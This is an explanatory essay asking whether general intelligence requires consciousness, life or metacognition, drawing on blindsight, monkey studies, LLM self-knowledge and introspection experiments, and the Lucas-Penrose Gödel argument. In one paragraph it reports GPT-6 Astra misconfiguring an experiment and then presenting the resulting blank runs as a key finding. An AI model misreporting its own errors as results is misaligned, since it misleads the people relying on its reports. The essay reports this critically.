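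Kleiner avoids the dilemma by defining biological naturalism as the claim that no single formal description captures what makes organisms conscious. If that claim is true, and engineers need a formal description of whatever they build, they couldn't design a conscious machine. But this definition doesn't explain why life should matter. People can also make things without a formal description, as brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone understood yeast.

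The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar complaint in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), saying that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property computers lack or why it matters. Ned Block has suggested one such property, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026). He thinks consciousness may depend on how neurons combine electrical and chemical signals, as well as on what they compute. At one stage of life, comb jellies have an almost entirely electrical nervous system, and they are not strong candidates for consciousness. But they differ from mammals in many other ways, any of which could be the reason.

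The field of diverse intelligence studies possible minds in unfamiliar forms. Noema's *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* includes cells, organs, cyborgs and AI among them. The commentary *Diverse Intelligence* argues that nobody is likely to find convincing limits on what could be conscious, because very simple systems have unexpected abilities and hybrids of evolved and engineered material exist.

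Seth supports his view by citing anthrobots, mobile clusters of human windpipe cells made by Michael Levin's group. Such cells normally stay in place, so Seth sees anthrobots as evidence of how much living matter can do. They could equally be evidence that people are bad at predicting what a material can do, which would be a reason not to rule out silicon.

Even if consciousness needs life, that might not rule out conscious computers. *Only what is alive can be conscious* describes an essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google argue that life is computational. They don't claim that AI can be conscious, but if they are right about life, a computer could perhaps be alive in the sense that consciousness requires.

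### If consciousness needs life, does intelligence?

If Seth is right that only living things can be conscious, a lifeless machine would have no experiences, but it would be less intelligent only if some ability required experience. Seth points out that a simulated storm gets nothing wet, whereas a good enough simulation of intelligent behaviour may be intelligent behaviour. A program that simulates a chess player well enough plays chess. But Seth leaves open the possibility that some biological forms of intelligence are too hard to simulate.

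People can do some things without being conscious of what guides them. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues (2008) studied a man left blind by strokes that destroyed the main visual area on both sides of his brain. He could still walk along a cluttered corridor without bumping into anything, although he wasn't aware of seeing the obstacles. But people with this condition, called blindsight, seldom use unconscious vision to start or plan an action, so conscious vision may help humans do things that unconscious vision can't. Because the man was conscious in other ways, his case doesn't show that a person could reason without any consciousness.

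Seth mentions three human abilities that seem closely connected with consciousness and that were difficult for AI systems when he wrote: generalising quickly to new situations, learning from small amounts of data, and metacognition. Learning from little data is still a plausible example of such a difficulty, since language models are trained on far more text than any person could read. Quick generalisation is now a weaker example, because GPT-6 Astra did well in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3.

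If consciousness needs life, and quick generalisation needs consciousness, then no lifeless machine can generalise quickly. A lifeless machine that did would prove at least one of these claims wrong. Biological naturalists could easily give up the claim about generalisation, because their theory is about experience and doesn't depend on that claim. They would then have to accept that quick generalisation requires neither consciousness nor life, and they would face the same choice whenever a lifeless machine acquired another ability thought to require consciousness.

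## Does intelligence need to monitor its own thinking?

Metacognition, the third ability on Seth's list, is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A student uses it when she notices she hasn't taken in a page and rereads it. Burnell and colleagues count it among their ten faculties, though they found large gaps in existing tests for it. They also quote a 2007 definition of artificial general intelligence that requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". By that definition, a system that couldn't monitor itself would not be generally intelligent, however many problems it solved. It might still do well across many unfamiliar tasks, depending on what self-monitoring contributes.

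### Two levels of thinking

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) sets out the model that most researchers still use. It divides thinking into an object level, which does the ordinary work, and a meta-level, which contains a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, which starts, continues or stops an activity. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking.

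Suppose a student is learning that the French word *écureuil* means "squirrel". She judges how well she knows the word and compares this with how well she needs to know it for the exam. If she doesn't know it well enough, she studies it for longer or tries another method, then judges again. Once she does, she moves on. Without monitoring, she could only give every word a fixed amount of time. If she had monitoring but no control, she would notice that she didn't know a word well enough but couldn't change how she studied it.

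People often misjudge their own memory and reasoning. In one experiment by Nelson and a colleague, students studied each item until they were sure they would remember it, but then recalled only 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens suggest that people sometimes base these judgements on what is still in short-term memory, which is a poor predictor of what they will remember later. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*, people who reason in a hurry may also take the ease of reaching an answer as a sign that it is correct. People act on their judgements even when those judgements are wrong, so Nelson and Narens treat introspection as an essential part of how memory works.

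### What is it worth to know which answers are doubtful?

If a 100-question test gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for a pass, a student who answers everything and gets 60 right scores 60 − 40 = 20. If she instead passes whenever she feels unsure, she might avoid 30 of her 40 errors but also pass on 6 questions she would have got right. With 54 right answers and 10 wrong ones, she would score 44, more than double her original score, without having learned anything new.

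Caution alone would not have helped. If she had passed on 36 questions at random, she would have scored about 13 on average, which is worse than answering everything. If *p* is the probability that her answer is right, her expected score for giving it is

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

She should therefore answer whenever she is more likely to be right than wrong. To do this, she has to tell her good answers from her bad ones, and knowing her overall success rate is not enough. A student who got 60% of the questions right and said "60% sure" about every one would be perfectly calibrated, because her confidence would match how often she was right, but she would not know which questions to skip.

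The benefit also depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. If wrong answers lost no points, passing would lower her score from 60 to 54. Many tests of AI systems don't deduct points for wrong answers, and Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that such tests encourage language models to guess. In medicine or engineering, a confident mistake can be much worse than admitting ignorance.

### People who perform well but monitor badly

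Psychologists have found several cases in which people can do a task without knowing how well they are doing it. One involves GY, a man with blindsight who was left blind on one side by a childhood injury. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey (2007) asked him to decide whether a pattern had appeared on that side and then to bet on his answer. He was right about 70% of the time, so he would have won most by always betting high. But he bet high on only about half of his correct answers. The researchers took this as a sign that he didn't know when he had seen something. Others have replied that people who dislike losing money may bet low even when they have a fair idea that they are right.

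Damage to the front of the brain can have a similar effect on people who see normally. Stephen Fleming and colleagues (2014) studied seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex. The patients did as well as healthy people on a visual task, but their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only about half as well as expected from their performance. They could judge the accuracy of their memories normally, which suggests that the brain has no single monitor for everything.

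Conversely, Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire reported in 1986 that some patients with amnesia, who could recall very little, were still good at predicting which answers they would recognise. Amnesic patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking, were bad at both recall and prediction.

These cases show that a person can see or decide well with poor self-monitoring, at least in laboratory tasks that require an answer every time. Such tasks don't reward passing or asking for help, so they leave out the situations where monitoring is most useful. Fleming's patients also kept some ability to judge their own perception, so their results don't show how someone would manage without that ability.

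### Monkeys that decline a test

Animals can't describe their confidence, but some will decline a test they are likely to fail. Robert Hampton (2001) showed two rhesus monkeys a picture, made them wait, and then usually let them choose whether to take a memory test. Picking out the right picture earned a peanut, a wrong choice earned nothing, and declining the test always earned a less appealing food pellet. Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. They also declined more often when Hampton had shown them no picture to remember.

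Some results of this kind have simpler explanations. In experiments by J. David Smith and colleagues, monkeys judged whether a box on a screen contained many dots or few, and could skip a trial. They mostly skipped boxes near the boundary between the two. They might have felt unsure, or they might have learned that such boxes seldom led to food. A monkey could learn this without knowing anything about its own mind.

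This explanation works less well for Hampton's monkeys, because they made their choice before the test appeared. Nothing about a picture showed whether they would forget it, so something inside the monkeys must have guided them. Critics such as the philosopher Peter Carruthers still doubt that it was a thought about a memory. A weak memory might directly make a monkey decline the test, without the monkey representing the memory as weak. But Smith's group found in 2013 that monkeys skipped much less when they had to keep something else in mind, while the extra task had far less effect on a response that meant "medium". Skipping may therefore take some effort, which we wouldn't expect of a simple learned reaction.

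The dispute matters for understanding what monkeys are aware of, but it matters less for understanding intelligence. A monkey that declines a memory test because its memory is weak gets as many peanuts as one that declines after thinking about how weak its memory is. To benefit from monitoring, a system needs an internal signal that tracks how likely it is to be wrong and a way to act on that signal, but it may not need thoughts about its thoughts.

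### Do language models know what they know?

Language models can state how confident they are, but those statements often contain little information. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports tests of ten models on multiple-choice questions about facts. Before any special training, the models' stated confidence had almost no connection with whether they were right. After the researchers trained the models to predict their own accuracy, the connection was much stronger in all ten, even on topics left out of the training.

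A model can do fairly well at such predictions without knowing anything about itself. A student who expects to fail a question on medieval Georgian tax law probably just knows that almost everyone would fail it. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate this general knowledge from self-knowledge. They asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six sets, covering subjects such as general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They then looked at questions that one model said it could answer and another said it couldn't. If those predictions reflect self-knowledge, the first model should do better on these questions.

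Which model had been more confident hardly ever mattered. Moran and Whiting found a small link, but it disappeared once they accounted for some models being better overall. The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Claude's predictions about itself were as good a guide to Gemini's results as to its own.

In mathematics, which looked like an exception, the models trained to reason step by step had tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting set this aside as a way around the question. That makes sense for measuring self-knowledge, but trying a problem is often a good way to find out whether one can solve it, and people do it too. The student in the scoring example would lose nothing by attempting every question before deciding which answers to hand in.

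Another of their results suggests that the models didn't use useful information they had. A simple statistical program analyzed the text each model wrote while judging its confidence. On three of the six sets of questions, the program predicted the model's success better than the model's own yes-or-no answer did. Yes-or-no answers are a crude measure, though, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study.

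### Can a model detect its own internal states?

A system might report more about itself than its confidence. A model that describes its thoughts may be repeating what people write about theirs, so we can't tell from conversation whether the description is accurate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first released in 2025, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by changing the model's internal state and asking whether it noticed.

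Lindsey recorded the activity inside Claude Opus 4.1 while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted the activity for ordinary text to get a pattern that stood for "all caps". He added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. In one case the model replied that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It gave this answer before anything it had written could have revealed the concept. With the best injection location and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time.

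Another experiment tested whether the model could tell its own words from someone else's. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model replied that the word was an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. It had apparently used a record of its earlier state to judge whether the word was intentional.

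Lindsey also found signs that models have some control over their internal activity. When he told models to think about aquariums while they wrote an unrelated sentence, their internal pattern for aquariums became stronger. When he told them not to, the pattern was weaker but still stronger than normal, much as people have trouble when they try not to think of something.

The study shows that a model's reports about itself can depend on its internal state, but usually don't, even in the best models. Lindsey warns that the other details in these reports, such as how intense a thought felt, may be made up. He also didn't show directly that the model represents a thought as its own thought, the same gap Carruthers sees in the evidence from monkeys.

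Later work has given mixed support. *Latent Introspection* (2026) argues that models can detect concepts that researchers injected earlier in a conversation. But when the researchers simply asked the model whether it detected one, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, too small a change to notice by talking to the model. The detection rate also depends on how willing a model is to answer. The scoring instructions in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) count a model's reply that it has no thoughts to detect as a failure, and Lindsey found that some older models did better after training that made them less likely to refuse.

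### Do second thoughts correct the first?

Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They often reach an answer, write that they should check it, and continue reasoning. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *First Try Matters* that this apparent self-monitoring seldom changes the answer. They analysed eight models' attempts at mathematics problems and marked every point where a model reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the passages that followed an answer ended with the same answer or another correct one. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

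These passages made up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas a sensible student would check more on the hard ones.

A good check should confirm a correct first answer, so a high rate of confirmation isn't a fault in itself. The failures that matter are those where a model repeats a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues also counted only what happened after the first answer, so they would have missed any mistake that a model caught before reaching it.

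Training on reflective text was still useful. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Models trained on the longest solutions were about 4 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points from later corrections. The models had apparently learned more ways to solve problems rather than how to catch their own mistakes.

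Mathematics problems have definite answers, which makes checking easier. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports systematic failures when models reflect on open-ended tasks, where they have to judge for themselves whether their work meets the requirements.

### Judging one's own work

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. The second habit helps to explain the first, because a model has no reason to revise a draft that it already rates above an expert's.

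*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the same tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A careful researcher who saw so many blank results would have suspected her own settings first.

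Poor monitoring can't explain every low score in these tests. For instance, the models also had trouble picking up Epoch's style from examples. Some systems now seem to learn from their own mistakes. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models improved substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game, which no earlier model had done.

A system can also manage with weak self-monitoring if something else checks its work. A model that submits every attempt to proof-checking software can make hundreds of errors and still end up with a correct proof, as long as it acts on the results. But no software can check whether a chart is clear or a research question is worth asking. A system that works alone on such tasks has to recognise its own bad work, or it will hand it in. General intelligence therefore probably needs self-monitoring in practice,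 though the monitoring can be imperfect, and the evidence gives no reason to think it must be conscious.

### Judgement that answers to the world

Some philosophers mean more by reflection than checking for errors. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation with representations, which computers already do extremely well. Judgement is careful thought in which the thinker takes responsibility for being right about the world those representations describe. Smith argues that neither machine learning nor any other approach available at the time would produce judgement.

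Suppose a navigation program calculates the best route on its map, but the route crosses a bridge that collapsed last night. The driver sees the gap and stops, because she knows that the map is supposed to match the road and is wrong if it doesn't. On Smith's account, she can do this because she distinguishes how the world seems from how it is and cares about getting it right. He thought this takes commitment as well as skill, since someone with judgement will give up a cherished belief if it doesn't fit the world.

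General intelligence requires some self-monitoring. Any system that works in unfamiliar conditions will sometimes make wrong assumptions about them, and it will keep failing if it can't revise those assumptions. GPT-6 Astra's blank results are a good example of reckoning without judgement, because the model analysed its data without checking whether they showed what it assumed. But AI systems do sometimes test their assumptions, as the better models in the bowl-stacking task did when they checked their grip instead of relying on the sensor.

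It is harder to show that a system must also care about the truth. Smith could say that those models only behave as if the world mattered to them. But unless not caring makes them fail somewhere, caring is something he values in human thought rather than a requirement for competent performance. He might predict that a system that doesn't care will give up its beliefs only in the kinds of case its training covered. Researchers could test this by putting systems in situations where a trusted source of information is wrong in a new way.

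### Stepping back from a desire

A person can also reflect on what she wants. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to stay clean to win, so when he takes the drug he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him. The other acts on whichever desire is strongest and has no view about which one should win. Frankfurt calls him a wanton and says he isn't a person in the full sense. He puts all non-human animals and very young children in the same group.

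In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that because people are aware of their desires, they can step back and ask whether a desire is a good reason to act. A nurse near the end of a long shift may badly want to leave early. Once she notices this desire, she has to decide whether it is a good reason to leave. Korsgaard thinks people decide by appealing to principles that express who they take themselves to be, such as a nurse or a friend. On her view, other animals don't face this problem, because they attend to the world and not to their own desires.

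The philosopher Gary Watson replied to Frankfurt that a desire about a desire is only another desire. If the addict's craving has no authority over him, it isn't clear why his wish to be free of it should have any. Watson thought the authority comes from what a person values. Korsgaard's principles are another answer to the same problem.

Frankfurt did not regard this kind of reflection as a condition of intelligence. He said that a wanton may be an excellent reasoner and think carefully about how to get what he wants. A wanton chemist could design a new drug as well as anyone else, and monitor her calculations for mistakes as she worked, but she would have no view on whether she ought to want what she wants.

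Reflecting on one's own thinking can still improve it. A scientist who notices how much she wants her theory to be true can ask a rival to check the data. But this kind of reflection, which is metacognition in Nelson and Narens's sense, protects a goal she already has. She doesn't have to ask whether the truth is worth pursuing.

The ability to question one's own goals matters much more for responsibility than for intelligence. We can ask the nurse why she left early, and we expect her to have considered whether she should. A machine that could solve almost any problem but could never ask whether its goal was worth pursuing would be very intelligent by most of the definitions researchers use. But if the goal turned out to be harmful, it would make little sense to blame the machine, and the people who gave it the goal would have to answer for what it did.

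## Does reflection let people see truths that no program can reach?

Monitoring one's own thinking helps to catch mistakes. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a person who reflects on how a program works can also recognise a truth that the program could never prove, so no program can be a complete model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument. Both arguments rely on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

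### A statement about its own proof

A formal system consists of axioms, which are accepted without proof, and rules for deriving other statements from them. Both must be precise enough for a computer to check any proof. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*).

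To find one, Gödel gave every statement and every proof its own number, much as a computer stores a page of text as a string of digits. Whether a proof establishes a statement then becomes a fact about two numbers, like the fact that 3 divides 12. A statement about numbers can therefore also be a statement about proofs.

Gödel then needed a statement that refers to itself. It can't contain its own number written out in full, because the extra digits would change the number. Instead, it describes a calculation: take a certain formula with a gap in it, and fill the gap with that formula's own number. The result is the number of the statement itself. If we call this number *g*, Gödel's statement is

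$$G:\ \text{no number is the number of a proof of statement } g$$

Suppose the system could prove G. That proof would have a number. The system could check this, so it would also prove that G is false. A consistent system can't do both, so it can't prove G. This is what G states, so G is true. To show that the system can't disprove G either, Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency. Barkley Rosser later constructed a different statement for which consistency is enough.

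The system can carry out most of this reasoning itself. It can prove that if it is consistent, then G is true. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which is impossible if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### The argument in steps

For every program that proves theorems, there is a formal system with exactly the same theorems, so Gödel's results apply to programs too. The argument that a mathematician is not a program runs as follows:

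1. Suppose that a program, F, can prove exactly the same arithmetic as I can.
2. I study F and write down its Gödel sentence, G(F).
3. My reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent.
4. I can tell that F is consistent, so I can see that G(F) is true.
5. F cannot prove G(F).
6. I can therefore establish something that F can't, so I am not F.

The same steps apply to any other program. If a programmer adds G(F) to F as a new axiom, the result is a different program with a Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas accepts that machines do much mathematics better than people and that the question they fail on is trivial, but he thinks one difference is enough to show that a mind is not a machine.

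### Which steps fail?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to step 4, in which I see that G(F) is true. As Salmon (2001) explains in *The Limits of Human Mathematics*, I have proved only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G(F) is true, I have to know that F is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because its axioms seem obviously true of numbers. But a program that captured everything a mathematician can prove might be as complicated as a brain, and she might have no way to tell whether it was consistent.

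Lucas could answer that she doesn't need to examine the program, because she knows that her own reasoning is consistent and that F matches it. Benacerraf replied in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted 2003) that she may be a program without being able to find out which one. She would then have no program to study in step 2. Even with a printout of the right program, she might not be able to prove that it matched her own reasoning, so she couldn't conclude anything about F from her confidence in herself.

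If a brain scan identified the program for her, she would be using evidence from outside F, as Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. There is no contradiction if F, given the same evidence, could derive the same conclusion about itself.

Lucas described the dispute as a game in which his opponent proposes a specific program and he finds its Gödel sentence. In a later rejoinder, *Satan stultified* (Lucas, reprinted 2003), he agreed with Benacerraf that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics. Even if Lucas defeated every program that a human opponent can propose, he might still be a program too complicated for any human to propose.

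Another reply is to reject step 3, the claim that my reasoning is consistent. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence, so Gödel's theorem doesn't limit it. Lucas answers that people's inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", because people give up a contradiction when they notice it. That describes people fairly, but it doesn't show that their methods are consistent. Early set theory, for example, seemed natural to mathematicians but turned out to contain a contradiction.

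A program could also correct itself. The logician Hartley Rogers imagined one that adopts unproved statements and drops them if they lead to contradictions. Lucas replied that its rules for doing this would still be definite, so it would have a Gödel sentence too. But Gödel's theorem, as Lucas uses it, applies only to statements that a program can list. There may be no program that can list the statements Rogers's program never drops, because a contradiction could always turn up later.

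People also have limits of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes a sentence that C. H. Whiteley devised in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Everyone else can see that it is true if Lucas is consistent, but this ability doesn't make them a different kind of thing from him.

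Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in 1951. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that people could never solve. He preferred the first option but didn't claim to have proved it. Krajewski (2020) accepts an even more modest conclusion, that we can't prove our own consistency.

### Penrose's second argument

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to show that a mathematician could recognise F as sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, because she could see that each of its axioms was true and each of its rules valid. Chalmers objects that a simulated brain may contain nothing like an axiom. It might carry out a huge calculation and output "yes" or "no". Logicians can translate any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as hard to understand as the program.

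In Penrose's second argument, the mathematician supposes that she is F, and she doesn't need to examine F. Since her methods of proof are sound, F must be sound, and so must F′, a larger system that consists of F and the extra assumption "I am F". The Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is therefore true, and F′ can't prove it. But she has just worked out that G(F′) is true by using only her own reasoning and the assumption that she is F, which is all that F′ contains. This means F′ can prove G(F′), which is a contradiction, so she is not F.

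Chalmers thinks the mistake is her certainty that her own reasoning is sound. Using an argument that Daryl McCullough suggested, he shows that this certainty leads to a contradiction even if she is not a program. Consider the sentence "I do not believe this sentence." If she believes it, it is false and she has made a mistake. She is certain that she makes no mistakes, so she concludes that she doesn't believe it. But that is what the sentence says, so now she does believe it.

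Penrose (1996) replied that the contradiction disappears if her certainty covers only statements that a particular computation will never stop. Gödel sentences are of this type, unlike "I do not believe this sentence." He describes an imaginary being that always knows whether such statements are true and can consistently trust itself. It is not a program, because no program could always be right about them.

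This answers the charge that trusting oneself is always contradictory, but it doesn't show that people are like the imaginary being. A program that was certain of its own soundness could follow Penrose's reasoning and conclude that it was not a program. It would be wrong, and it couldn't discover this by checking how certain it was. We would need some other reason to think our certainty is better founded than the program's.

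The logician Solomon Feferman also found the argument from Gödel unhelpful, although he thought it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer. His review, *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995), doesn't discuss the second argument. Feferman writes there that mathematicians find proofs through insight and rough guesses, not by mechanically searching every possible proof. But a program doesn't have to search that way either.

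### Programs that add their own consistency

A program can do what Lucas does, at least for a while. It starts with Peano arithmetic as system 0. System 1 adds the statement that system 0 is consistent, system 2 adds the statement that system 1 is consistent, and so on. The program can generate all these systems and combine them into a larger one, system ω. System ω can prove that each numbered system is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency. System ω + 1 adds the statement that system ω is consistent, and the sequence continues. The labels are ordinals, which extend counting past all the ordinary numbers.

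Alan Turing studied such sequences, which he called ordinal logics, in 1939. According to Feferman, Turing showed that they eventually prove every true statement of the form "every number has property P", where a computer can check whether a given number has P. One such property is not being the number of a proof of G. In 1962 Feferman proved that adding a stronger kind of statement at each stage yields every truth of arithmetic.

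This only moves the difficulty to the labels, though it seems to overcome Gödel's limit. To go beyond the ordinary numbers, a program needs a rule that describes all the earlier stages. Some rules that look suitable are actually circular, so that a system is used to justify itself, and no program can identify all the good rules without also accepting bad ones. Turing's proof even uses rules that are good only if the statement being proved is true, so anyone using them to prove it would already have to know that it was true.

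Nobody has shown that people can always choose the right rule. Lucas says a mind can always go one step further than a machine, but Chalmers suggests that the rule needed for the last step may be too complex for us to recognise as valid.

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that Peano arithmetic can establish its own consistency in a sense that Gödel's second theorem doesn't exclude. He gives a method that takes any proof in the system and produces a second proof that the first doesn't end in a contradiction, rather than proving a single statement about all proofs. Peano arithmetic can verify that this method always works. An inconsistent system could verify this too, since it can prove anything, but Artemov replies that his argument also includes an ordinary mathematical proof of consistency, which would fail for an inconsistent system.

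Artemov says this dismantles Lucas and Penrose's argument. His method does weaken Lucas's claim that a machine can't reflect on its own consistency. But it adds no new theorems to Peano arithmetic, which still can't prove its Gödel sentence, so Putnam's and Benacerraf's objections are still needed.

### Quantum states in the brain's cells

If Penrose is right about mathematicians, something in their brains must do what no computer can simulate. He looked for it in a gap in quantum physics. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, but anyone who measures it finds only one. Penrose proposed that gravity makes superpositions collapse into single states, and that no program could calculate the outcome.

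The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape and transport materials. *Time-Irreversible Quantum-Classical Dynamics of Molecular Models in the Brain* (2025) describes the resulting theory, in which superpositions form in tubulin, a protein whose structure is supposed to shield them from disturbance. Microtubules exchange information, their shared quantum state collapses, and the result can affect the neuron's behaviour.

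The main physical objection is that the brain is warm and crowded, and collisions with other molecules quickly destroy superpositions. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) reports that the physicist Max Tegmark estimated they would last about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds in microtubules. A nerve impulse takes about a thousandth of a second, ten billion times as long. In 2002, Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition, and calculated 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos, 2025) uses a different model and gives about 10<sup>−6</sup> seconds. All these figures are calculations, and even the longest is about a tenth as long as a nerve impulse.

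In 2023, Aarat Kalra and colleagues reported that energy from light travels further through microtubules than they had expected, and that two anaesthetics shorten that distance. In 2024, Sana Khan and colleagues found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas than they did without the drug. Microtubules may therefore play a part in anaesthesia. But their many ordinary functions in neurons could explain the effect, and neither experiment showed a superposition lasting long enough to affect a neuron's firing.

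Showing that a collapse was non-computable would be harder still. Any experiment produces a finite list of results, and for every finite list there is a program that prints it. Researchers would therefore need a well-tested theory of collapse that implied no program could calculate the outcomes.

### If the biology is right but the logic is wrong

If microtubules sustain useful quantum states but the argument from Gödel fails, brains might be quantum computers. A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than an ordinary one, but an ordinary computer can solve the same problems if it has enough time and memory. Microtubules could therefore make a brain quicker or more efficient without letting it reach truths that no program can. Engineers might need quantum hardware to copy such a brain at full speed, but they could still build an intelligent machine that worked differently.

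Quantum states might instead matter for consciousness, which was Penrose's main interest. Chalmers doubts that they would explain much, because it is no clearer why a quantum process in a microtubule would produce experience than why a computation would.

If the logic is right, no program could match everything a human mathematician can do in principle. The AI proofs of 2026 would not change that, because a program can prove many famous theorems and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. But Lucas allows that a machine could simulate any one piece of human behaviour, just not all of it at once. A machine that could learn chemistry, run a business and comfort a friend would be generally intelligent even if it could never prove a particular sentence of arithmetic.
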